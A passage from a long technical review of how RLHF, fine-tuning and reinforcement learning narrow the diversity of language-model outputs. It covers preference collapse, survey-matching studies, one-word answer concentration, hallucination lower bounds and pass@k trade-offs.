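In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note the classic criticism that the Borda count can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. They also point out that many developers replace the raters' labels with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model. The answer most raters prefer would then win, but a 51–49 split would enter the data as unanimous.

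### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences, "preference collapse". It shows that this can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly and β is 1. If M0 produces A 99 times as often as B, then G produces A 99.0% of the time whether 51% of raters prefer A or 51% prefer B. Replacing the KL penalty with one based on another f-divergence does not remove this bias.

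Their experiments suggest that such lopsided starting points are common. When they drew two responses to the same prompt, a Llama 2 reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is part of the reason, since every extra token lowers a response's probability.

Xiao and colleagues propose dropping M0 and adding the entropy of M to the average reward, with a weight of 1. This is Huszár's complete objective with the reward in place of log H(x). The model that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), so a 51–49 split among raters stays 51–49 in the output. Training a small model, OPT-1.3B, this way raised its perplexity from about 7 to 2,344, probably because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones and their small probabilities add up.

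A restricted version applies the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably probable under M0 and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. On Llama 2 7B, it lowered the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

However, matching preferences is not the same as covering human text. If people write answers A and B in the ratio 50 to 30, but 90% of them prefer to read A, a preference-matching model produces A and B in the ratio 90 to 10.

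Researchers later looked for ways to avoid a single score. Nash learning from human feedback aims to train a model whose answers no other model's answers would beat on average. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) argues that this can preserve minority preferences, because under the paper's assumptions there is rarely one answer that a majority prefers to every other. If two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time. But if there are only two answers and 51% of raters prefer A, the best strategy is to give A every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning the model with groups of raters in proportion to their share of the population.

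### Narrow demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning uses no preferences and minimises a forward KL, but it can still narrow the output because its target is the distribution of the demonstrations. A low loss can guarantee only that the model covers those demonstrations. If a style guide leads contractors to write A 95% of the time, a perfectly trained model will also give A 95% of the time, regardless of what other people would have written.

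The choice of data can narrow the output in pre-training too. Developers select and filter the corpus, and the text they remove has no weight in the loss. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible forward KL to its corpus and still be unable to write something that people often write.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide evidence that fine-tuning brings a model's variety into line with its data, whether the model started with too little variety or too much. They measured how often two samples for the same prompt match. In the four-answer example, two human answers match 38% of the time and two answers from Model 2 always match. They prove that this probability differs between model and data by at most the square root of the forward KL. At 0.01 nats, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. The bound is uninformative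 above 1 nat, so it is of little use for long texts.

They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on answers to three large social surveys. Before this, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough survey data, the ratio was close to 1 for all four. They also fine-tuned the models on human solutions to programming problems. The models' ratios for structural similarity started between 0.74 and 1.64, and those above and below 1 both moved towards it. Forward-KL training therefore increased variety when the data were more varied than the model.

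### Which stage removes the variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) cite earlier studies that trace the loss of diversity to different stages: DPO in storytelling, the reward stage in creative tasks and supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. They compared three types of Olmo 3 7B model, whose developers released the data and the checkpoints. The Think model was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained on data from more sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs and measured how much their meanings differed, averaging over 15 tasks.

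| Change as a share of the pre-trained model's diversity | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity in both full pipelines came from the stage that minimises a forward KL. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the narrow data, since two related teachers produce similar answers. When the Instruct developers continued fine-tuning on broader data, a median of 40% of the lost diversity returned. The two pipelines still ended with almost the same diversity, so the broader data affected when diversity was lost more than how much remained.

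RL-Zero kept its variety partly because training changed it less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 56% for the pre-trained model and 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can reduce variety much more than the table suggests. In Instruct, it removed 37% of the original diversity on GSM8K alone. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that such training reduced the variety of answers even to questions the model had not yet solved.

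Comparing several methods on equally narrow data also helps separate the effect of the data from that of the method. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on everyday dilemmas with two possible answers, each reflecting a cultural value such as individualism or collectivism. The training data always favoured the same value. Under supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, the models increasingly favoured that value by default, even on topics absent from training. With supervised fine-tuning, they did so on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. One-sided data thus had a similar effect under a forward and a reverse KL.

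The models also became worse at arguing for the other side on request, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched it. Prompts such as Verbalized Sampling rely on the model following such instructions, so they may recover less of the lost variety after heavier training. Dierking and colleagues found that a little training on recognising the two sides restored much of the ability to argue for the other side without greatly changing the models' default behaviour.

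### Changing the data and nothing else

A direct test of this view would keep the RLHF objective, β and the algorithm fixed, and change only the reward data so that different good answers receive equal reward. If the data cause the narrowing, the model should keep the good answers in roughly the proportions M0 gives them. If the direction of the KL or the sampling causes it, the model should still lose modes.

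Existing methods that change preference data do not quite provide this test. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes DivPO, which keeps rare, high-quality answers, and other methods that reward novelty. Favouring rare answers could offset a loss of diversity that raters did not cause. GX-Chen and colleagues' "1 or 2" experiment comes closer. Nearly every run collapsed even though both numbers earned the same reward, so biased raters cannot be the only cause.

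This view is harder to separate from the view that the target is the cause, since both predict that exactly equal rewards would preserve variety. They differ on how equal the data must be. Suppose M0 gives two answers equally often, and a developer wants neither to become more than twice as common as the other. At β = 0.1, raters can favour one answer by at most 51.7% to 48.3%. At β = 0.01, the limit is 50.17% to 49.83%, and measuring a preference that precisely would take about 80,000 comparisons of the same two answers.

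## The view that a model should not cover everything people write

The explanations so far treat the loss of variety as a fault, but on another view it is much of the purpose of later training. People make mistakes, insult each other and repeat rumours, so a model that matches H does these things as often as people do. Suppose 80% of people asked to multiply 17 by 24 write 408, and the rest get it wrong. A perfect copy of H gives a wrong answer one time in five. A model that always writes 408 has an infinite forward KL, but anyone who wants the right answer would prefer it to the copy.

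### Learning from text without producing it

A developer can remove unwanted text from the training data, or keep it and teach the model to distinguish it from the rest. In *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a collection of forum posts and replies, Korbak describes a project on pre-training with human preferences that used both methods. For filtering, the team kept the best-scoring quarter of documents and made four training passes over them. By the earlier formula for omitted text, the filtered distribution has a reverse KL of log 4, or 1.39 nats per document, from the full one.

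In the other method, the team put a marker before each sentence. About the safest 5% of sentences got a "good" marker, and the rest got a "bad" one. The model learned from all the text, and a user could ask for safer text by starting with the "good" marker. When the researchers started with the "bad" marker, the models tended to write toxic text. The models had therefore covered the abuse in their data, but ordinary users need not see it. Korbak also guessed that corrupting the "bad" sentences would make the model less capable in its "good" mode, which would mean that some text is worth learning from even though nobody wants the model to write it.

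### Policies and generative models

Maximising reward treats a language model as a policy, a rule for choosing actions, while pre-training treats it as a generative model, which represents a distribution. Korbak and colleagues think the generative view suits language models better. In a forum post about their paper, Korbak and Perez argued that they would not want a model to produce only one output, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and that output were the best. Their example of collapse was a model rewarded for any text containing the word "Paris". It ended up writing "Paris" as often as it could, although a single mention earned the full reward.

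Several commenters disagreed, including Christiano. He accepted Korbak's distinction between choosing a target and approximating it, but thought that training should often lead to a policy with no randomness, because the model should pick the output that looks best given its beliefs. Suppose exactly one of two fixes for a bug works, and the model gives fix A a 70% chance and fix B a 30% chance. If it picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it succeeds 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if it always picks A.

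Randomness can help when a developer draws several independent samples from the model. The next table gives the chance that at least one attempt fixes the bug.

| Attempts | Always A | A 70%, B 30% | Best random mix | A first, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 70% (always A) | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% | 79% (A 70%, B 30%) | 100% |
| 10 | 70% | 99.2% | 99.9% (A 52%, B 48%) | 100% |

With ten attempts, the best mix is almost even, so it no longer matches the model's beliefs. A model that can see its earlier attempts does better still, without any randomness. Christiano likewise argued that if the task is to solve the problem given that the previous tries failed, an answer gets less reward the more it resembles those tries, so the best policy does not keep repeating itself. Christiano thought that only a minority of language model use involved drawing several samples. Drawing several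 samples is now routine in training, since algorithms such as GRPO compare several answers to every prompt.

Another commenter pointed out that collapse to a bad output is different from collapse to the best one. The "Paris" model collapsed to bad text, and its reward depended on only one word. The commenter argued that if variety is valuable, it should be part of the objective. Christiano gave the example of a developer who wants ten different samples from ten parallel runs. Rewarding differences between the samples would be a more direct way to get them than keeping the model close to web text.

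Korbak replied that the disagreement was mostly about what a language model is for. A model that acts in the world has a distribution over actions for each situation, and reward training will probably reduce each distribution to a single best action. "Arguably, that's what you want in RL," Korbak wrote. But for a conversational system that serves as a source of knowledge and common sense, closeness to human text might be valuable in itself.

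Korbak also gave a reason that does not depend on valuing variety: no reward model is perfect, and a model of human text already contains knowledge and values that the reward model may lack. Another commenter added that people may never be able to judge whether a complex answer is true, and that staying close to existing data would then limit the harm from their bad feedback.

The commenters are right about a single decision with a correct reward, because no mixture of outputs can have a higher average reward than the best output. Korbak's argument from imperfect rewards is stronger, but it supports staying close to M0 only until someone has a better reward. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models train without a KL penalty, so in effect they agree with the commenters. But even with a correct reward, a model trained to always pick A gives A a probability of 1, so a developer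 can no longer tell from the probabilities that A had only a 70% chance of working.

### The cost of covering rare text

An imperfect model usually can't cover rare human text without also covering a good deal of text that nobody would write. Suppose 1% of people continue a sentence with a particular unusual word, and the model can only narrow this word down to 1,000 candidates. The forward KL is lowest when the model gives the candidates a total probability of 1%, 99.9% of which goes to words that nobody would use there. The reverse KL is lowest when the model omits all 1,000, and is then only 0.01 nats.

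Small errors like this compound over a long text, as in the earlier example of a model that gives 1% of its probability to impossible tokens. Each unsuitable word also becomes part of the context for the rest of the text and can make it worse.

Truncated sampling deals with the problem after training, by removing improbable tokens during generation. Top-p sampling, which Zhang and colleagues used in the MixCE experiments, keeps more tokens when the model is less certain, whereas top-k always keeps k. Suppose a model gives four sensible tokens 40%, 30%, 15% and 10%, and spreads the last 5% over 50,000 others. With p = 0.9, top-p keeps only the four sensible tokens. When one token has 95%, top-p keeps only that token, but top-k with k = 4 also keeps three poor ones.

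Omissions compound too. Even if a model matches people exactly, truncation that drops the rarest 10% of continuations at each step leaves only 0.5% of 50-token human texts, weighted by how often people write them. Yet truncation brought the output of Zhang and colleagues' largest GPT-2 model much closer to human writing, probably because it mostly removed the model's own errors. Truncation helps less when a model has fewer errors among its improbable tokens, as with their MixCE model.

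### Calibration and invented facts

Covering rare facts has a similar drawback. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Any model that gives every string a positive probability will sometimes hallucinate, but this does not tell us how often. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate under conditions that ought to favour the model.

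In their setting, every training document is true and states at most one arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday. The training data don't indicate which unseen statements are true. A model is calibrated if, when we group statements by the probability it gives them, each group appears as often in the model's output as in new human documents.

If 20% of new documents state a fact that is absent from the training data, the missing mass is 20%. A developer can estimate it from the share of training documents whose fact appears only once. A model that only repeats facts from its training data is not calibrated, because it gives them 100% of its probability when they make up only 80% of new documents. To be calibrated, it has to give about 20% to statements it has not seen. If the facts are people's birthdays, each unseen birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so almost all of that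 20% goes to false statements. The hallucination rate of a calibrated model is therefore at least roughly the missing mass.

The word "roughly" covers an error term, given in *Innovation* (2026), which reviews these bounds and adds further lower bounds. In the general version, this term is of order Kn/|U|, where K is an upper limit on the number of true facts, n is the number of training documents and |U| is the number of unseen statements. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, the bound guarantees nothing once the corpus has about a million documents. Kalai and Vempala remove n from the error term by also assuming that the training data give no clue about which unseen facts will come up most often. In another version, they allow some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one.

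The theorem applies to any calibrated model, however it was trained. By Pinsker's inequality, a small enough KL divergence in either direction makes a model nearly calibrated, so it would hallucinate too. The direction matters when no available model is close to H. In the birthday example, a model that repeats facts from the training data in their true proportions has an infinite forward KL, but a reverse KL of only −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats. A model that guesses birthdays can have a finite forward KL, but its reverse KL is infinite because nobody in the example states a false birthday. Reverse KL is therefore lower for the model that leaves out what it has not learned, which is also the model most people would prefer when asking for a birthday.

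The result does not cover facts that follow a pattern. For example, a model can learn to multiply and then correctly answer problems it has never seen. The result also does not force an assistant to invent birthdays, since the assistant can answer "I don't know". That answer departs from the distribution of the documents, but it is better than a guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a later paper by Kalai and colleagues, extends the analysis to errors in general and to models that reason or search for documents. As an example, it reports that three popular models all failed to give the correct title or year of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The analysis relates producing valid text to recognising it. Suppose a classifier has to separate valid statements from errors in a mixture, where half the statements are valid and come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked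 uniformly at random. We can turn a language model into such a classifier by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

Every error that this classifier accepts has a probability of at least 1/|E| under the model, so if it accepts 10% of all errors, at least 10% of the model's output is wrong. Suppose it also rejects 10% of the valid statements, weighted by how often people make them. A calibrated model then gives about 10% of its probability to rejected statements. Very little of this can go to valid statements, because each rejected one has a probability below the threshold and errors vastly outnumber valid statements. Most of it must go to errors the classifier rejects, so the model is wrong at least about 20% of the time, twice the classifier's error rate.

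Kalai and colleagues think that later training could reduce such errors but that the usual tests discourage it. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. Whether reward training removes invented facts therefore depends on how the reward scores "I don't know".

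### Breadth and validity without probabilities

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a more abstract version of the problem, called generation in the limit. A language here is an infinite set of valid strings. An adversary picks a language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, a generator that knows the list but not the adversary's choice must produce a new one.

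Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable list of languages, some generator that sees example strings from one of them will eventually produce only new, valid strings in that language. Learning theorists had long known that for many such lists, no method can identify which language the examples come from. A generator can therefore produce valid text even when it cannot determine exactly which strings are valid.

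Their generator may become narrow, however, and later researchers asked whether it has to. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, and separately Charikar and Pabbaraju, showed that for many lists of candidate languages, no generator can both stay valid and cover the whole language. A small example shows why. Let the candidates be the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each number i, the set of all positive whole numbers except i. A generator can easily stay valid by always producing a number larger than any it has seen. If some number i is missing, the generator will eventually pass it and make no more mistakes.

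Now suppose the generator has a set of possible outputs at each step, and this set, together with the numbers already revealed, must eventually equal the language exactly. The adversary reveals numbers until the generator covers every number. If that never happens, the generator fails when the language is the full set. Otherwise, the adversary then holds back some number i and reveals the others. If the generator never drops i, it fails when the language is the set without i. If it does drop i, the adversary reveals i, keeps revealing numbers until the generator covers every number again, and then holds back another. The adversary can repeat this forever, so the generator never settles on the full set.

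The generator has to give up exact coverage, but it can still be broad. In the example, it could allow every number above the largest one revealed so far, which leaves out only finitely many numbers at any step. Kleinberg and Wei later proved that for any countable list of languages, a generator can stay valid and still produce at least a fixed positive share of the target language's strings, counted in order.

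These theorems assume that all the text shown to the learner is valid, that each string is either valid or not, and that time is unlimited. They don't estimate how much variety a real model must lose. They do undermine the idea that, given unlimited data, a good enough learner could always have both full breadth and full validity.

### Where variety is worth having

Defenders of variety can accept all these results and reply that many uses depend on a set of outputs, which average reward cannot capture because it scores each output alone. If a thousand pupils ask for a story about a dragon and all get the same excellent one, each pupil might like it, but a teacher who reads all thousand would not. Creative work therefore calls for many different good outputs, but not for as high a proportion of bad ones as people write.

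Similarly, when a developer searches over many samples and a program can check the results, as with the two bug fixes, the developer wants attempts spread over every approach with a reasonable chance of working. This often means spreading them more evenly than people would.

Training also needs some variety in the model's outputs, because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model tries, and a batch of samples often misses rare ones. For this purpose, variety is only a way to find a better policy, so the developer could give it up once training ends.

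An agent that acts once on a user's behalf usually needs only the best action for the situation, unless an opponent can predict its choices. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who notices that a player always picks rock can win every game, but wins only a third on average if the player picks at random. Randomness also protects against inputs that a fixed method would handle badly. Some sorting programs, for example, choose at random how to divide a list, so that no particular order of items is always slow to sort.

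Questions on which people disagree are harder. If opinion divides 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority view never shows users the minority view, and a model that samples views in those proportions still gives each user only one side. An answer that explains both would serve most users better, so an assistant needs to be able to describe the range of human views but does not have to adopt one at random.

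A model that simulates people does have to reproduce H, with its mistakes and prejudices in the right proportions. A pollster who simulates survey responses needs unpopular opinions as well as popular ones. A trainee teacher who practises on simulated pupils needs some of them to get 17 times 24 wrong.

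## How much of the human range is lost, and whether it can be recovered

Polls give the clearest measure of how much variety a trained model has lost, because they record what share of people chose each answer. For a question with four options, H is a known list of four percentages, which we can compare directly with the model's answers.

### Survey answers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They turned 15 Pew Research Center polls into OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions, and recorded the probability that nine models gave each answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. If the public divides 60 to 40 on a question and a model gives the majority answer 99% of the time, the forward KL is 1.18 nats and the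 reverse KL is 0.46.

Santurkar and colleagues scored the match between a model and a group of people from 0 to 1, with larger penalties for answers further from the group's on the scale of options. Against political moderates, OpenAI's pre-trained davinci scored 0.79 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.71. A model from AI21 Labs hardly changed with feedback training, from 0.810 to 0.804. The answers of text-davinci-003 resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. Asking models to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved the match, but only modestly.

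Later studies sampled many answers and counted them. They often report the total variation distance, the share of answers one would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question and a model always gives the majority answer, the distance is 0.4.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave 100 OpinionQA questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model answered as 100 personas, each with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. They repeated the request 50 times for each of 100 persona-question pairs, and in 57 pairs the answer never changed. One person might well give the same answer 50 times, but people who share those six attributes often disagree, and the simulation leaves that disagreement out.

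GPT-4o's answers, pooled over all the personas, had an average distance of 0.46 from the public's. By Pinsker's inequality, this implies an average KL divergence of at least 0.42 nats in either direction. Personas built from the attributes of people who had answered each question gave a similar distance of 0.48, so the choice of personas did not cause the gap.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three pre-trained models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about economics, to find out how much of this comes from post-training. The models replied freely, as if in an interview, and another language model matched each reply to one of four options. The researchers also asked each model to state directly what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' answers and those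 of the public and six groups within it.

| Model | Sampled, pre-trained | Sampled, post-trained | Stated, pre-trained | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The pre-trained models' samples were closer to human answers in every comparison, even though the researchers had raised the post-trained models' sampling temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. But the pre-trained models did not reproduce H accurately. A uniform distribution over the four options would score 0.271, about the same as they did. The pre-trained models beat the uniform distribution much more clearly on a measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option. The comparison is also limited because the two kinds of model received different prompts, between 13% and 21%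 of the pre-trained models' replies were unusable, and the poll dates from 2019.

Post-trained models also roughly doubled the differences between groups, while the pre-trained models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Exaggerating these differences can hide a loss of variety within each group. Suppose two groups of equal size split 60–40 and 40–60 on a question, and a model gives everyone in each group that group's majority answer. The model's answers have a distance of 0.4 from each group's real answers, but when pooled they split 50–50, as the population does.

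A model can also match the average human answer without matching the spread of answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models with a 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea, whose unpublished data the models are unlikely to have seen. The models reproduced reasonably well how purchases changed between conditions. But no model matched the spread in the number of packets people bought better than a baseline that ignored the conditions and used the overall human distribution. Some models that matched the human average well did worse than this baseline.

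### One-word answers from current models

Psychologists have also recorded what people say when asked for an example of a category, such as a tree or a fruit. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 prompts like "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to releases from autumn 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Records of people's answers were available for 20 of the categories.

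The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees that models named, compared with 31% for people. For fruit, 14% of people named orange first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were orange.

These figures count repeated answers from each model but only one answer from each person, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote for its most frequent answer in each of 14 categories. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's. The models' votes were about as varied as 2.2 equally common answers, and people's were about as varied as 8.9. Yet 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had given. Like Model 2 in the four-answer example, the models mostly stayed within the human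 range but covered little of it.

The human norms are only a rough match for the models' task, because they come from US undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could. The norms also include habits that developers might not want models to copy. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, but the models named it in only two of 820 answers.

Some of the concentration existed before post-training. Parikh compared the probabilities that pre-trained models gave to about six leading answers in each category. These models gave the highest probability to the other models' most common answer in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Post-training made that answer more likely, and in the pipelines Parikh could inspect, most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning.

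How much the output narrows depends on choices the developer makes after pre-training. DeepSeek built two of the models, v3-0324 and v3.2, on the same pre-trained base. v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and v3.2 did so in 7. Reasoning before answering seems to narrow the output too. Of 25 models with optional reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

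### Open-ended writing

There is no list of human percentages for stories or essays, so studies of longer text mostly compare models with each other. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-n sampling and RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF generalised better to new kinds of input than supervised fine-tuning, but its outputs for a single prompt were much less varied. On some measures, they were also more alike across different prompts. A model that always writes the same summary of a given article, but very different summaries of different articles, has only the first problem.

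In 2025, Peter West and Christopher Potts compared pre-trained and aligned models on tasks that call for unpredictable outputs. Aligned models favoured 7 when asked for a random number, and in games such as rock-paper-scissors they became almost fully predictable in some situations. Their creative writing was more pleasant but less original. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

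Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4o, which chose 7 in 97% of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 10. From 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of requests, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. These tests measure distance from a uniform distribution, which differs from H because people are also bad at choosing randomly.

The best-known recent study is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the University of Washington. It won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025. According to the university's Allen School (2026), the team collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and more than 31,000 human preference labels. They reported that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. In their main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses appeared to form just two clusters,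 one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this evidence. The original study turned each response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and treated two responses as similar if the similarity between their embeddings exceeded a threshold such as 0.8. Its baseline was responses to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even if they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that did express different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

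Some of the effect remains after this correction, because the original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The original study collected no human answers to its prompts, so it is still unclear how much less varied the models are than people. Parikh's results are stronger evidence on this question, but they cover only one-word answers.

The corrected account of the time metaphors still shows limited variety. In a new sample of 750 responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and in the original authors' data the share was 90.2%. Only 3.3% of the original responses involved weaving, so there was one dominant idea and many rare ones, with no second large cluster. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

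### How the measure changes the answer

One way to count ideas is by their effective number, the exponential of the entropy in nats. It equals the number of ideas when all are equally common and is lower when some are more common than others. In the four-answer example, the effective number is 2.8 for human answers and 1 for Model 2.

For the 750 time metaphors, the effective number is 6.2 if every comparison counts. However, 132 responses offered several metaphors, and most of these responses came from five of the 15 models. Among the responses that gave only one metaphor, the effective number is 1.9. Users who ask for a single metaphor usually get a river, though a response that lists several does show some variety.

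Measures of variety also differ in whether they count bad outputs. In 2025, Alexander Shypula and colleagues proposed measuring variety only among outputs that meet a standard of quality. Preference-trained models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, used less varied words and sentence structures than pre-trained and supervised models. But they produced more good outputs with distinct content, because more of their outputs met the standard, not because the good ones differed more from each other.

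A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a pre-trained model gives a usable answer only 20% of the time, but its usable answers cover 20 ideas equally often. A post-trained model gives a usable answer 95% of the time, but its usable answers cover only five of those ideas, also equally often.

| Samples | Distinct usable ideas, pre-trained | Distinct usable ideas, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
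| 10 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 30 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

A user who reads ten samples gets more than twice as many ideas from the post-trained model, but that model would never produce the other 15 ideas, however many samples were drawn. Shypula and colleagues' result can therefore be true even if post-training causes a large loss of coverage. Their measure is the better guide for someone who wants several good answers from a few samples. It is less suitable for judging how well a model represents H, because people write plenty of text that would not meet its quality standard.

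### Asking for the distribution instead of a sample

A model that never says "orange" when asked for a fruit still gives that answer some probability, because training never lowers a probability to exactly zero. Whether the answer is lost in practice depends on how rare it has become and whether a different request can bring it back.

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 requests. On some tasks of this kind, the most probable token was more than 14 nats ahead of the next, so the second answer would appear less than once in a million samples. Raising the temperature divides this gap, but OpenAI's maximum of 2 would still leave the second answer at about one in 1,100. A 70–30 split would need a temperature of about 17, which would also make every other unlikely token far more common.

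Asking the model to state the distribution works much better. When GPT-4o was asked once per OpinionQA question for the percentages, its average distance from the public fell from 0.46 to 0.22. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found the same pattern in two other social surveys. On the US General Social Survey, for example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers was 0.056 to 0.090 when models gave single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 when they stated a distribution. But the models were usually worse than a simple baseline at predicting a particular person's answer.

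So post-training has not removed the model's knowledge of how opinions divide. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, two of the three post-trained models stated the distribution more accurately than their pre-trained versions, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than any of the six, with a distance of 0.142. Asking a model to state the distribution recovers information about H, which is enough for a pollster who only needs the totals. It is of little use to someone who needs a thousand different simulated interviews, because a model cannot list every possible interview with its probability. For jokes and poems, the Verbalized Sampling prompt recovers some of the range by asking for several outputs at once.

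Changing the prompt can also spread out individual answers. Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the persona, which reduced the average distance on OpinionQA from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and introductory phrases had almost no effect. The added variety was partly realistic, since the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans followed the real differences more closely. But the method relies on the model being sensitive to the order of the options, which is a fault in other settings. The result was also still much less accurate than asking the model for the percentages.

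Asking for something unusual may only replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. The models named 12 distinct fruits, compared with 4 when the same models were asked simply to name a fruit.

Further training can close more of the gap. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained a model to sample answers in the proportions of a stated distribution. On questions from a set of global opinion surveys, its median error was 86% to 92% lower than that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small instruction-tuned model. The prompt for these questions lists the target probabilities, so the result shows only whether the model can sample from a distribution it has been given. On a separate task whose prompt did not list them, the error was still 56% to 69% lower.

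Jang and colleagues tried to undo the training instead. They took the difference in weights between a pre-trained model and its instruction-tuned version, scaled it, and added it back to the pre-trained model. For Qwen2.5, the average distance from a set of simple target distributions was 0.20 with none of the difference, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. Removing all of the difference restores the original sampling, but it also removes everything else the model learned from instruction tuning.

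### Repeated sampling and pass@k

For problems with checkable answers, one can test whether a solution is still available by sampling many times and calculating pass@k. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Benchmarks average success rates over problems, so they can hide a loss on an individual problem. Suppose a pre-trained model solves an easier problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and the harder one 0.01% of the time. Its average success rate has still risen from 16% to about 45%.

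| Attempts per problem | Pre-trained model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks almost three times as good. The pre-trained model overtakes it at seven attempts and solves nearly everything within a few hundred. The trained model could still solve the harder problem, but would need about 10,000 attempts on average. Whether that solution counts as lost depends on how many attempts we can make.

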